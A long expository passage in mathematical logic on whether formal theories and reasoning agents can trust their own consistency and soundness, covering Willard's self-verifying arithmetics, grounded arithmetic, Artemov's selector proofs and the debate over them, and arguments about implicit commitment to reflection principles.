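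Suppose the agent with the log reasoned in W, and an entry recorded that φ has a proof in PA, where φ has the form "every number passes the test A". The agent could use φ at once, but only because the third group includes trust in PA as a set of axioms.

An entry recording a proof in W itself is less useful. From the fourth group, the agent can conclude that ¬φ has no proof in W, so it can stop looking for a refutation. But W can't infer φ from this, because it would have to prove that any number failing the test, however large, gives rise to a refutation, and it can't prove that objects of the necessary size exist.

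W cannot prove full reflection for sentences of the form "every number passes the test A". Halbach's short argument against general self-trust uses only D1, which W satisfies because it can verify any particular proof. So there is a sentence γ of this form, equivalent in W to its own unprovability, for which W does not prove □γ → γ. A theory can therefore assert its own consistency and still be unable to prove that its proofs of such simple sentences are reliable. The argument doesn't rule out a proof of the conditional for the φ in the log. Willard's 2011 paper explores a substitute for the usual reflection principles.

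### Instinctive faith

Willard (2011) wrote that his axioms partly formalise an "almost instinctive form of faith" in a theory's own consistency, and he acknowledged that this is less than a proof. In 2013 he proposed that human beings get their motivation to think partly from an unconscious and very limited appreciation of their own consistency. In 2020 he predicted that AI systems would be more effective if they had as much awareness of their consistency as his methods permit.

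The self-consistency axiom seems to express trust without justifying it. If excluded middle is added to W as a schema of logical axioms, the new theory contains the same declaration of its own consistency, adjusted to cover the new kind of proof. The declaration is true for W but false for the new theory. A reasoner using either theory would have the same instinctive faith in its consistency, so that faith can't be evidence that the theory is consistent.

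The evidence that W is consistent comes from outside W. As Willard explains, PA can prove that W is consistent if PA is, so people who already believe PA is consistent can conclude that W is too. This gives them a good reason to accept W's axiom asserting its own consistency. The axiom doesn't help someone who doubts PA, as Voevodsky did. Whether a reasoner could be entitled to believe in its own consistency without any argument is a separate, philosophical question.

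The weak theories are also not much like human reasoners. Mathematicians reuse lemmas of every complexity and assume that any two numbers have a product, and a theory that allowed both could not consistently contain the axiom. Willard expects people to have some form of self-justification because he finds it hard to imagine how they could motivate themselves to think without it. But acting on one's theorems doesn't require any belief about one's own consistency. Perhaps people do need such a belief for psychological reasons, but the theorems about W don't show whether they do.

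These theories do show that believing in one's own consistency need not be self-defeating. A reasoner can hold the belief as a single axiom that covers all its own proofs, whereas in Sergei Artemov's approach PA proves the consistency of its parts one after another. But a theory's weakness only allows it to adopt that axiom without becoming inconsistent, and does not provide a proof of it. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (Visser, 2026) discusses a 1976 result that, under certain assumptions, a very weak arithmetic called PA⁻ does not prove the consistency of any theory. Georg Kreisel dismissed results of this kind as not meaningful, arguing that such a theory can hardly reason about proofs, but Visser rejects his argument.

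### Changing the logic instead

Willard weakens arithmetic but keeps classical logic. Grounded arithmetic, which Bryan Ford and others have developed since 2025, keeps multiplication but drops the assumption that every sentence is true or false.

*Have a thing?* (Bobrow, Ford and Milenković, 2025) develops grounded arithmetic for reasoning about programs that may never finish. In it, one can define a sentence L as ¬L, which is the Liar paradox and would make a classical theory inconsistent. In grounded arithmetic, evaluating L never ends, so L has no truth value. To refute a sentence p by deriving a contradiction from it, one must first prove p ∨ ¬p, and any attempt to prove this for L is circular. Similarly, a = a is provable only if the computation of a ends with a value. The paper calls this principle *habeas quid*, roughly "have a thing" before reasoning with it.

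Bobrow and colleagues used the proof-verification program Isabelle/HOL to check a small core of the system, in over 35,000 lines of code. The core is consistent, can express every computation, and proves every closed expression that evaluates to "true". A classical theory could not have all these properties, but Gödel's theorems assume classical logic, so they do not rule out the combination here.

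A stronger version, reflective grounded arithmetic (RGA), comes closer to self-trust. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) reports machine-checked proofs that RGA is consistent and that it proves addition and multiplication total. In RGA, "for every x, φ(x)" is true if RGA's own proof search finds a general proof of φ(x), and false if it finds a number for which φ fails. If the search finds neither, the statement has no truth value, which can happen even if RGA proves φ(n) for each number n separately. RGA also restricts conditional proof. Deriving q from the assumption p does not always establish "if p, then q", because p may have no truth value.

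*Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines truth for the whole language of RGA within RGA, which is impossible in classical arithmetic by Tarski's theorem. For each formula that RGA proves, it also proves that the formula is true. Like D1, this result covers one formula at a time, so it does not give an agent that has lost a proof the general principle it needs, that whatever RGA proves is true. The machine-checked proof of RGA's consistency is in Isabelle/HOL, a classical system far stronger than RGA. It should reassure anyone who trusts Isabelle/HOL, but a reasoner limited to RGA would need a proof in RGA.

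RGA also cannot certify that its unbounded searches have definite yes-or-no answers, according to *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026). Looking for a proof of a sentence is one such search. An accurate log entry settles whether the sentence has a proof, because the search would eventually find it. For a sentence that is not in the log, the agent can't assume that a proof either exists or does not.

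A more radical proposal limits the number of steps in any inference. *Consistent ultrafinitist logic* (2021) describes what it calls a possible consistent logic with strict bounds, and suggests that the logic may be able to prove the consistency of ultrafinitist arithmetic and so lead to mathematics that verifies itself. The paper does not prove this, and it leaves to future work both proving results about the logic within the logic and checking them by computer.

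The paper's reason for this hope is that reasoning about proofs always takes longer than the proofs themselves. But this seems to be a difficulty, because a reasoner with a fixed limit on steps would then run out before it could vouch for all the proofs within that limit.

Such a logic also faces a charge of circularity if it is expected to provide its own foundation. *A potentialist conception of ultrafinitism* (2025) argues that if an account of ultrafinitism restricts itself to feasible terms and proofs, one has to know what ultrafinitism is before the account can explain it. But the paper adds that the same charge applies to classical arithmetic, which assumes that one can write 1+1+…+1 with 2^100 terms, although nobody could ever finish writing it.

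## Proving consistency one derivation at a time

Willard weakened arithmetic, and Ford weakened its logic, so that a theory could assert its own consistency. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, leaves PA as it is and changes the statement to be proved. He claims that PA does prove its own consistency, provided we read consistency as a series of statements about single derivations:

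C(0), C(1), C(2), …

Here C(n) is ¬Prf(n, ⌜0=1⌝), the statement that n does not code a proof of 0=1 in PA.

PA proves every C(n) if it is consistent, but this alone doesn't give a consistency proof within PA. Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) illustrates the gap with a familiar argument. Every line of a derivation is true of the natural numbers and 0=1 is not, so each C(n) is true and PA can prove it by calculation. The argument is correct but uses a notion of truth for all arithmetical sentences, which PA cannot define. Artemov therefore looks for something between a proof of each C(n) and a proof of Con(PA).

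### Selectors and verifiers

A serial property is an infinite sequence of sentences F₀, F₁, F₂, … generated by a primitive recursive function, which is an algorithm whose loops all have a number of repetitions fixed before they start. A selector proof of a serial property in a theory T has two parts:

- The selector is a primitive recursive function s that computes, for each n, the code of a proof of F_n in T.
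- The verifier is a single finite proof in T that the selector always succeeds, T ⊢ ∀x Prf(s(x), ⌜F_x⌝).

Artemov finds the same two parts in David Hilbert's programme. In the 1920s, Hilbert wanted to prove mathematics consistent by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. His method required an operation that turns any derivation into a special form, and a proof that the operation always works and that no derivation in that form can end in a contradiction.

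Mathematicians also use selector proofs without calling them that. One example is the proof of complete induction, the principle that every number has a property if each number has it whenever all smaller numbers do. In PA this principle is a series of sentences, one for each formula ψ. The textbook proof is a recipe for proving each sentence by applying ordinary induction to "every number below x satisfies ψ". Artemov argues that if such recipes don't count as proofs in PA, then PA does not prove complete induction either.

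In 2021 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi put a puzzle to Artemov that shows how a selector proof of consistency works. The theory T_ω combines the axioms of PA, PA + Con(PA) and so on through all the finite stages. Any derivation D in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage T_n. Con(T_n) is an axiom of T_ω, so T_ω proves that D does not end in 0=1. This seems to prove the consistency of T_ω within T_ω, which would contradict Gödel's theorem. Artemov answered that the argument is a valid selector proof but doesn't prove Con(T_ω), because the axiom Con(T_n) it uses depends on the derivation, and no single proof can use all of these axioms.

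### The proof for PA

PA has no axioms asserting the consistency of its parts, so Artemov's selector has to prove any such facts it uses. Like Pudlák's polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), it uses partial truth definitions, but it fits the definition to one derivation at a time. In *The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2020), the selector takes the code d of a derivation and proceeds as follows.

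1. It finds a number n such that no formula in the derivation has more than n alternating blocks of quantifiers.
2. It writes down the truth definition Tr_n for formulas of that complexity, together with PA's proofs that Tr_n behaves as truth should.
3. As in Pudlák's argument, it proves that each line of the derivation is true according to Tr_n and that 0=1 is not.
4. It concludes that 0=1 is not a line of the derivation, which gives C(d).

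If a number does not code a derivation at all, a calculation is enough. Every step consists of string manipulation with a predictable number of repetitions, so the selector is primitive recursive. PA can also prove that each step always succeeds, which supplies the verifier:

PA ⊢ ∀x Prf(s(x), ⌜C(ẋ)⌝)

The truth definition has to change with the derivation. If PA had a single formula that it could prove true of every line of every derivation and false of 0=1, it could conclude that no derivation ends in 0=1, which is Con(PA).

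### Why Con(PA) does not follow

The verifier shows that PA proves ∀x □C(ẋ), whereas Con(PA) is ∀x C(x). For a particular number k, PA can remove the box. It has the code s(k) of a specific proof, so small reflection gives C(k). To remove the box for all numbers at once, PA would need

∀x (□C(ẋ) → C(x))

which is an instance of uniform reflection. With that instance PA would prove Con(PA), so if PA is consistent it can't prove the instance.

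*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that PA proves ∀x F(x) exactly when there is a compact selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), …. A selector proof is compact if PA can show that all the proofs the selector produces use axioms from one finite list. PA proves uniform reflection for every finite list of its own axioms, so it can infer ∀x F(x) from a compact selector proof of the instances. Conversely, an ordinary proof of ∀x F(x) uses only finitely many axioms, and substituting a number into it gives each instance, so the resulting selector proof is compact.

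In 2019, the logician Lev Beklemishev asked which consistency proofs Gödel's second theorem rules out. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency: A New Foundational Landscape*, answers that among proofs of PA's consistency in PA, the theorem rules out the compact ones, which use only finitely many axioms. His own proof is not compact, because derivations with more quantifier alternations require induction for more complex formulas, and no finite list of axioms covers every case.

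Goodstein sequences provide another example of this behavior. They are sequences of numbers that typically grow enormous before they fall to 0. For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, and Gadsby shows that PA also has a selector proof of the whole series of these statements. But PA does not prove the general statement that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

### Does the series express consistency?

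Artemov's case for the series rests partly on non-standard models, which satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. Con(PA) is false in some of them, but only because an extra element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0=1". No actual derivation has such a code. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is too strong, and that nothing about real derivations follows from its unprovability. In the mailing-list post *Forward: Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2019), he compares the usual reading of Gödel to claiming that x² + 1 has a real root because the complex number i is a root.

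Freund rejected the comparison because the real numbers are a definite set inside the complex numbers, whereas there is no set of non-standard numbers, since the notion makes sense only relative to a particular model. In another post in the 2019 discussion, Chow pointed out that Gödel's theorem is about actual, finite derivations and shows that, if PA is consistent, none of them proves Con(PA).

A later paper, *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov, 2025), sets out to justify using the series as the definition of consistency, but it unintentionally shows that proving every sentence in the series provable is weaker than proving every one true. It formalizes "every sentence in the series is true" as one arithmetical sentence and proves in PA that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). So PA can't prove that every sentence in the series is true, although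 it does prove, through the selector, that every one is provable. The series is weaker than Con(PA) in the sense that adding its members to PA as separate axioms gives no new theorems. But a reasoner who wants to get from "PA proves every C(n)" to "every C(n) is true" must already trust PA's proofs of these sentences.

Chow also identified the premise in dispute. The usual conclusion from Gödel's theorem assumes that any elementary proof of PA's consistency can be formalized in PA as a proof of Con(PA). Artemov denies this, since an elementary argument might treat each derivation differently. Chow thought that one could reasonably hold this view but that it wasn't new. He suggested that it had not become mainstream because people hesitate to count infinitely many elementary proofs as one elementary proof. The verifier partly answers this worry, since it is a single finite proof, but it again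 proves only that the instances are provable.

Chow had a sharper objection to Artemov's remark that a scheme is provable by elementary means if each instance is. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and anyone can confirm a true instance by calculation. If someone proved the conjecture with advanced mathematics, every instance would be provable by elementary means, so Artemov's remark would imply that the conjecture is too. Artemov replied that he had not yet stated his principle in a general form. Requiring a verifier blocks the inference, because PA would have to prove that all the instances are provable, and their truth alone is no reason to think it can.

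### A selector that works by cases

A much simpler selector also satisfies the definition. Given d, it checks whether d codes a proof of 0=1. If not, it writes out the check as a proof of C(d). If so, it derives C(d) from 0=1, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA easily proves that this selector always succeeds, but the procedure gives no reason to believe that d never codes a proof of 0=1.

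Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, used the same argument by cases to show how weak ∀x □C(ẋ) is. The theory IΣ₁, a small part of PA, proves the corresponding statement for every theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, even inconsistent ones such as PA with 0=1 added as an axiom. Heck likened the notion to Rosser's version of consistency, which some inconsistent theories also satisfy.

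Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood him. His 2019 paper had introduced this statement as a technical notion and described it as inferior to his real proposal, an informal consistency proof that PA can formalize. Heck answered that Artemov's informal proof is an informal proof of the same weak statement.

Gadsby, who works at the same institution as Artemov and takes no side in the dispute, gives a general result that explains Heck's. Let F(x) be a property that a computation can decide. Then PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly when PA proves

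Con(PA) → ∀x F(x)

Suppose PA proves that every instance of F is provable. If some F(k) were false, PA could also prove ¬F(k) by calculation, which would contradict Con(PA). Conversely, suppose PA proves that if Con(PA) holds, every instance of F is true. Then PA can prove that each F(k) is either true, and so provable by calculation, or false, in which case PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(k).

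If F is C, the conditional is Con(PA) → Con(PA), so the existence of a selector proof that PA is consistent is no more informative than this tautology. For another theory W, PA has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when PA proves that if PA is consistent, so is W. Aleksandar Ignjatović already noted this in 1994.

The equivalence also marks how far the method can go. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any theory containing it. Otherwise PA would prove

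Con(PA) → Con(PA + Con(PA))

and PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's theorem. PA does have selector proofs for some theories stronger than itself, such as PA with slow consistency. Adding another layer of selectors doesn't extend the range. Gadsby shows that if PA can prove, for each x, that a certain computed proof establishes F(x), and can verify that it always can, then small reflection already gives an ordinary selector proof.

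### The informal proof

Artemov agrees that the selector working by cases does not prove consistency. He requires an informal, or "contentual", proof that the theory is consistent, and a formal version to check that the informal proof uses only the theory's own axioms. His own selector is based on an informal argument that every line of a derivation is true, while the selector that works by cases is based only on the observation that a contradiction would let one fake the required proof.

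Artemov gives the same answer to the objection that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including any statement of its own consistency. An inconsistent theory would also have the formal proof, but the informal proof would fail. In 2026 he adds that the traditional approach relies on informal judgement too, since logicians have to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's formula does not.

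This answer is coherent, but it means that the formal proof contributes very little. Artemov's own selector doesn't distinguish consistent theories from inconsistent ones either. In the 2024 paper he extends it to every theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. A derivation D in T is a proof in T of each of its lines, so the selector uses D to prove that the lines are true according to Tr_n. The construction doesn't require T to be consistent. Let T be PA + 0=1, and let D be the single line 0=1. The selector then proves in T that 0=1 is true according to Tr_n, proves that it isn't, and concludes that D does not contain 0=1. A computer checking the verifier for this selector would find no mistake.

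PA differs from PA + 0=1 in that its axioms are true, and the informal proof relies on accepting them. The proof is useful to someone who accepts all of PA's axioms but distrusts talk of truth for arithmetic as a whole, since it needs only one partial truth definition at a time. It gives nothing to someone who doubts PA's induction axioms, because it uses them.

The comparison with Rosser's formula is only partly fair. The derivability conditions give a formal test that Rosser's formula fails. For selectors, Artemov acknowledged in 2020 that he had no clean formal criterion for what counts as a consistency proof, though he thought logicians lacked one for consistency formulas too.

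### What the agent with the log can do with a selector

Freund asked Artemov what one gains by proving PA consistent in this sense, since the series, unlike Con(PA), does not guarantee that PA's theorems of the form "every number passes the test A" are true. Artemov answered that trust in consistency can now increase, because a small part of PA, enough to handle partial truth definitions, proves all of PA consistent. But that small part proves only that PA proves each C(n). The selector produces proofs in PA that use induction for increasingly complex formulas, so anyone who accepts C(n) because of these proofs must still trust PA.

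Artemov also claims that a formal proof of "every number passes the test A" no longer needs the added assumption that PA is consistent. But if PA proved a false sentence of this form, PA would be inconsistent, and some number d would code a proof of 0=1. The selector would still produce a PA-proof of C(d), even though C(d) would be false. So someone who relies only on the existence of formal proofs still needs to assume that PA is consistent.

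The series C(0), C(1), C(2), … does not help the agent that has lost its proof of φ. The selector needs the code of a derivation as its input, and the agent no longer has the code. Even if the agent recovered the proof, C(d) would only establish that the proof does not end in 0=1, which the agent could see by reading the last line. To justify φ, the agent would use small reflection, which goes directly from the recovered proof to φ.

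The series that would help the agent has one statement, □_n φ → φ, for each proof length n. Pudlák's method of proving these statements is itself a selector. It takes n as input, and the agent still has n in its log.

A selector proof does not guarantee that an agent with limited resources can run the selector, because the definition allows any primitive recursive function, including ones whose outputs grow like towers of exponentials. For the consistency series, the amount of computation is moderate. The selector that works by cases only has to check d and write out the check, which takes a number of steps polynomial in the length of d. Partial truth definitions also allow proofs of polynomial length. But either way, the agent does more work than it would by looking at the last line of d.

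Other series can be far more expensive. If one allows selectors that are not primitive recursive, then for any function f that PA can prove total, however fast it grows, Gadsby constructs a decidable property G for which PA has a selector proof but every selector must produce codes larger than f(x). The property is defined by

G(x) ↔ no number up to f(x) codes a proof of G(x)

If a selector produced a proof of G(k) with a code of at most f(k), then G(k) would be both provable and false. Gadsby calls such examples rather artificial and says that primitive recursive selectors seem more than enough in natural cases.

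### Has a barrier to self-verifying AI disappeared?

In November 2026, Artemov wrote that his result "removes a long-standing perceived logical barrier" to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. He argues that formal systems face no intrinsic obstacle to verifying their actual derivations, so the remaining problems in making AI safe and reliable are engineering, alignment and formal verification. He adds that the result gives a reasoner a finite certificate of consistency, which it can check once instead of trusting infinitely many derivations.

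If "actual derivations" means derivations that the system has been given, there was no barrier to remove, because PA could always check a given proof and use small reflection to infer its conclusion. The limits that Gödel and Löb found concern proofs the system has not checked, and the selector proof does not change those limits.

An AI system also couldn't test whether its own axioms are consistent by checking such a certificate, because the inconsistent theory PA + 0=1 has a certificate of the same kind, and a proof checker would accept it. Artemov's requirement of an informal proof is meant to rule out such cases, but a proof checker cannot apply it. A person or another system would have to judge whether the axioms are true, which the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary.

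Artemov also uses the result to argue against J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who claimed that human minds surpass machines because a consistent machine cannot establish its own consistency. The selector proof shows that PA can formalize one elementary argument that people might give for its consistency. But a defender of Lucas and Penrose could restate their argument in terms of Con(PA), which most mathematicians accept and PA does not prove. A better reply is that people accept Con(PA) because they trust PA's axioms, and a machine could also adopt Con(PA) as a new axiom.

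## What could justify accepting soundness without a proof

An agent can add Con(T), or reflection for T, to its axioms, but the resulting theory may be inconsistent even if T is consistent. If T is consistent, no proof in T can rule this out. Philosophers have therefore looked for reasons to trust T other than proofs in T. Some argue that anyone who accepts T is already committed to T's soundness. Others argue that a reasoner can be entitled to believe that T is consistent without having an argument for it.

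### Implicit commitment

When Turing studied sequences of ever stronger theories in 1939, he saw Gödel's theorem as a method as well as a limitation, because it shows how to extend any system of logic to a more complete one. Feferman turned this into a claim about what people accept. In 1991 he wrote, as quoted by Halbach, that the acceptability of the larger systems is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". In 1988 he had made the stronger claim, quoted in Horsten's *On Reflection* (2021), that reflection uncovers what one "ought to accept, on the same fundamental grounds". The philosopher Walter Dean, who argues against the idea, named it the implicit commitment thesis. According to the thesis, anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory T is thereby committed to certain statements that T does not prove.

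It seems odd to accept every axiom and rule of T but refuse to say that its theorems are true. The obvious argument for their truth is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that this argument relies on a theory of truth, which T does not contain. Someone who gives the argument has accepted both T and a theory of truth, and the soundness of T follows from the two together, so it was not implicit in accepting T alone.

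Łełyk and Nicolai found an argument that does not mention truth. They consider theories in the language of arithmetic whose axioms a computer can recognise in polynomial time. They write I(T) for the set of statements that accepting such a theory T commits a person to, and they assume two principles about I(T).

- INVARIANCE. If a polynomial-time procedure converts every proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in U, and S^1_2 (the theory matched to polynomial time) proves that it does, then I(U) includes I(T).
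- REFLECTION. If S^1_2 proves that φ(k) is an axiom of T for every number k, then "for all x, φ(x)" belongs to I(T).

From these they derive that I(T) contains uniform reflection for T, provided T includes S^1_2. The derivation goes as follows.

1. Choose a formula φ(x). Let T⁺ have all the axioms of T and also, for all numbers p and k, the sentence Prf(p, ⌜φ(k)⌝) → φ(k), where Prf is the proof relation of T.
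2. S^1_2 proves that all these sentences are axioms of T⁺, because T⁺ contains them by definition. So by REFLECTION, I(T⁺) contains ∀p ∀x (Prf(p, ⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)).
3. This is logically equivalent to ∀x (□φ(ẋ) → φ(x)), which is uniform reflection for φ.
4. Each of the new axioms is an instance of small reflection, so T already proves it. S^1_2 can prove this for all p and k at once.
5. To convert a proof in T⁺ into a proof in T, one replaces each new axiom with its proof in T. By INVARIANCE, I(T) includes I(T⁺), so it contains uniform reflection for φ.

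A reasoner with limited resources can follow each of these steps. To recognise a new axiom, it only has to check that the sentence has the right form, not whether p codes a proof. The proofs of small reflection have polynomial length, so the conversion in step 5 takes polynomial time, and S^1_2 can verify it. Łełyk and Nicolai's first version of the argument, from 2022, allowed conversions that make proofs exponentially longer. The later version shows that the argument doesn't need them.

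Each principle is weak on its own. INVARIANCE alone requires nothing beyond T's theorems, because it is true when I(T) is the set of those theorems. For a theory like PA, whose induction axioms all come from one scheme, REFLECTION alone gives only sentences that the theory already proves. Even together, the principles require nothing beyond the consequences of T plus uniform reflection for T, because the set of those consequences satisfies both.

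### What the two principles assume

The argument is even shorter for consistency. Let T⁺ consist of T and all the sentences C(n) of Artemov's series, written for T. S^1_2 proves that T proves every axiom of T⁺, so the two principles put ∀x C(x), which is Con(T), into I(T). This is the same step from "T proves every C(n)" to "every C(n) is true" that Artemov's selector proofs could not justify. Since T can't prove that the step is correct, accepting both principles must already involve some trust in T.

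The argument also works for PA + 0=1, because S^1_2 proves that this theory proves every C(n) too. So a person who accepts an inconsistent theory is committed to its consistency. That isn't absurd, since such a person is committed to everything anyway, but it means that the commitment is no evidence that T is consistent. The result is worse for PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent, because a person who accepts this consistent theory then has contradictory commitments. Halbach objects to limiting the thesis to sound theories, because the reasoner has to be able to check whether the thesis applies to its theory. It would then have to know that T is sound before it could learn that it is committed to T's soundness.

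INVARIANCE is doubtful when a person accepts T for a particular reason. Suppose a mathematician accepts PA because each of its axioms seems evident from the idea of counting. The extra axioms of T⁺ are about codes of proofs and are not evident in this way. She can justify any one of them by reading its proof in PA, but she can't read all the proofs and knows only that they exist. If she accepts all the extra axioms because these proofs exist, she is already assuming that whatever PA proves is acceptable, which the argument was supposed to show.

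One argument for INVARIANCE is that it would be strange for a person's commitments to depend on which of two lists of axioms she wrote down, when she can verify that they are equivalent. INVARIANCE applies only when S^1_2 can verify the conversion, so it covers Pudlák's artificial lists, which add the consistency of another theory one number at a time, only if S^1_2 can prove that the other theory is consistent if the original one is. But even Brauer, who defends implicit commitment, ties it to a fixed description of the axioms, arguing that a person may be in a position to accept one axiomatization of a theory and not another.

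REFLECTION assumes that the numerals name everything the theory is about. Halbach mentions a theory with the axioms P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, and "some x does not have the property P". It is consistent, because that x could be a non-standard element with no numeral. REFLECTION would commit anyone who accepts this theory to "every x has the property P", and so to a contradiction. Someone who takes the theory to be about the ordinary numbers shouldn't accept it, so the example does not count against REFLECTION for a reasoner like the agent. The problem is more serious in set theory, because most sets have no names. Łełyk and Nicolai can extend the argument to a version of set theory with names for the finite numbers, but it then gives uniform reflection only for statements about those numbers. If they add a name for every set, REFLECTION adds nothing, because the new names do not occur in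 the axioms, so whatever T proves about an arbitrary one of them it also proves about all sets.

Brauer calls a statement mathematically certain for a person if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it, and offers Robinson arithmetic as an example of a theory that is certain in this sense. He argues, without using a second list of axioms, that if the axioms of T are certain, then so is □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ is true). Doubting it, he says, would require a plausible scenario in which T proves φ but φ is false, and in any such scenario one of the axioms would also have to be false.

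This argument assumes it is certain that if T's axioms are true and T proves φ, then φ. Suppose T has finitely many axioms, as S^1_2 does. T proves all of them, so within T this premise is equivalent to □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem T proves that only if T proves φ. So everything in Brauer's conclusion that goes beyond T is already in the premise. The premise is very plausible, but people who find it obvious are probably relying on the argument about truth that Brauer wanted to avoid.

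Brauer thinks his argument probably does not extend to theories that are justified but less than certain. The argument assumes that justification for the axioms carries over to everything they entail. If this held for ordinary justification, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, because they would then also be justified in believing 0=1.

### Can a reasoner stop at T?

Dean (2015) objected that some people have good reasons to accept a theory and nothing beyond it. He calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements the theory does not prove (definition as reported in Colclough 2024, *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*). If such theories exist, the implicit commitment thesis is false for them.

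Dean gives two examples. One is finitism as William Tait analysed it in 1981. A finitist accepts only functions that one can construct from the idea of a finite sequence, and Tait argued that the theorems she can prove are exactly those of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory much weaker than PA. The other is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the truths one can see directly from an understanding of the natural numbers. According to Isaacson, Gödel's unprovable sentence isn't one of these truths, because seeing that it is true also requires the concept of provability in PA and the belief that PA is consistent.

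Brauer replies that the finitist never accepts PRA as a whole. She can accept each axiom individually, but to see that all of them are acceptable she would need a general concept of function, which finitism does not allow. The thesis applies only to someone who accepts a theory under a description of all its axioms, so it does not apply to her. Brauer concedes more to Isaacson, agreeing that a creature could understand the numbers well enough to accept PA but have no general concept of proof, and so not be in a position to accept reflection. He therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have this concept, as people can.

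These replies protect the thesis, but they don't help an agent that wants to avoid the commitment. The agent with the log meets both of Brauer's conditions, because it has a program that recognises all the axioms of T and its log is about proofs.

Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, propose a compromise. Accepting a theory always commits a person to a fixed set of principles about truth, such as the principle that all its axioms are true. Colclough explains that these principles prove no new arithmetical statements for theories of moderate strength. Whether the person is also committed to reflection depends on why she accepts the theory, and in particular on whether her reasons for accepting induction extend to formulas that contain the word "true". If they do, she can prove by induction on the length of proofs that every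 theorem of PA is true. If not, she can accept PA without being committed to reflection. This is more permissive than the later argument from INVARIANCE and REFLECTION, also co-authored by Nicolai, which puts uniform reflection into I(T) whatever the reason for accepting T.

The later argument has a surprising consequence for a strict finitist such as Chow's Ulphia. Suppose she accepts S^1_2. S^1_2 does not prove that 2^x exists for every x, but for each particular number k it has a short proof that 2^k exists. If 2^x exists, so does its square, 2^(2x), so the proof can reach the exponent k by repeatedly doubling and adding 1, in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits of k. S^1_2 also proves that this method always works. Uniform reflection for S^1_2 therefore implies that 2^x exists for every x.

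Uniform reflection for S^1_2 also implies the rest of PA. For any formula φ and number k, S^1_2 can derive φ(k) from φ(0) and "φ(x) → φ(x+1)". The proof builds up k from its binary digits, as Pudlák's short proofs of finite consistency do, so its length is polynomial in the number of digits of k. Uniform reflection then gives induction for φ. If Łełyk and Nicolai are right, anyone who accepts S^1_2 is committed to PA.

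A strict finitist could reasonably take this as an argument against the principles. She can't use the excuse Brauer gives for Tait's finitist, because S^1_2 has finitely many axioms and she can write them all down. But she may reject REFLECTION, arguing that a method for proving each φ(k) is no reason to believe φ(x) for numbers beyond any she could reach. So although a reasoner with feasible means can check every step of the argument, its conclusion takes them outside feasible arithmetic altogether.

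### How far the commitments go

If accepting T commits a reasoner to T plus uniform reflection for T, the same argument applies to the stronger theory. Łełyk and Nicolai study what happens when this step is repeated, for theories that contain elementary arithmetic, which proves that 2^x exists for every number x. They index the stages by ordinals and let the reasoner at each stage use all the commitments of earlier stages. They prove that the commitments include every repetition of uniform reflection below ω², the ordinal one reaches by counting through all the finite numbers infinitely many times. They conjecture that the argument reaches at least ω^ω.

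The repetitions may require very long proofs. In their proof, each further stage can raise the length of a formal proof to some fixed power. The length therefore stays polynomial for any fixed number of stages, but to cover all the finite stages at once, they allow proofs of up to x^(x^x) binary digits at stage x. For x = 10, that limit is a number with about ten billion decimal digits. The shortest proofs may be much shorter than this generous upper bound, but their result does not show that a reasoner with limited resources could carry out many repetitions.

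No stage proves reflection for itself, not even the infinite ones, because Löb's theorem applies to each enlarged theory just as it did to T′. Brauer draws a similar conclusion about certainty. Suppose some list of axioms captured exactly the mathematics we can be certain of, and we were certain that it did. Then we would also be certain that the axioms were consistent, which they do not prove themselves.

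Halbach's overthinking objection is that accepting a reasonable theory may commit one to a contradiction if one reflects for long enough. His example adds to PA a truth predicate that obeys the usual laws for "not", "and" and "for all", even for sentences that themselves mention truth. This theory proves no arithmetical sentences that PA does not prove. One can then add the statement that everything the theory proves is true, then the corresponding statement for the new theory, and so on. Every finite stage proves only true arithmetical sentences, and so does the theory that combines them all. But adding the statement that everything the combined theory proves is true produces a contradiction.

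PA without the truth predicate does not lead to this result if its axioms are true, because reflection then adds only truths. One could also call Halbach's starting theory unreasonable, but he points out that this would require explaining what makes a theory unreasonable. Still, the example shows that a reasoner can't test its commitments by checking that the first few stages go well.

Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". He thinks that when people accept a theory such as PA, they are quick to assume that a structure satisfies it or to adopt a theory of truth for it. They put together an informal soundness proof, forget what they added, and conclude that soundness was implicit in PA all along. This seems to explain well why reflection for PA feels so natural. It doesn't refute the argument from INVARIANCE and REFLECTION, which doesn't use a notion of truth, but that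 argument also adds those two principles to T.

### Entitlement to believe in consistency

Horsten agrees with Dean that a person can rationally accept PA and nothing more, so he rejects Feferman's claim that one ought to accept reflection. He defends the weaker claim that a person who accepts PA is permitted to believe that it is consistent, and can come to know this without justifying it.

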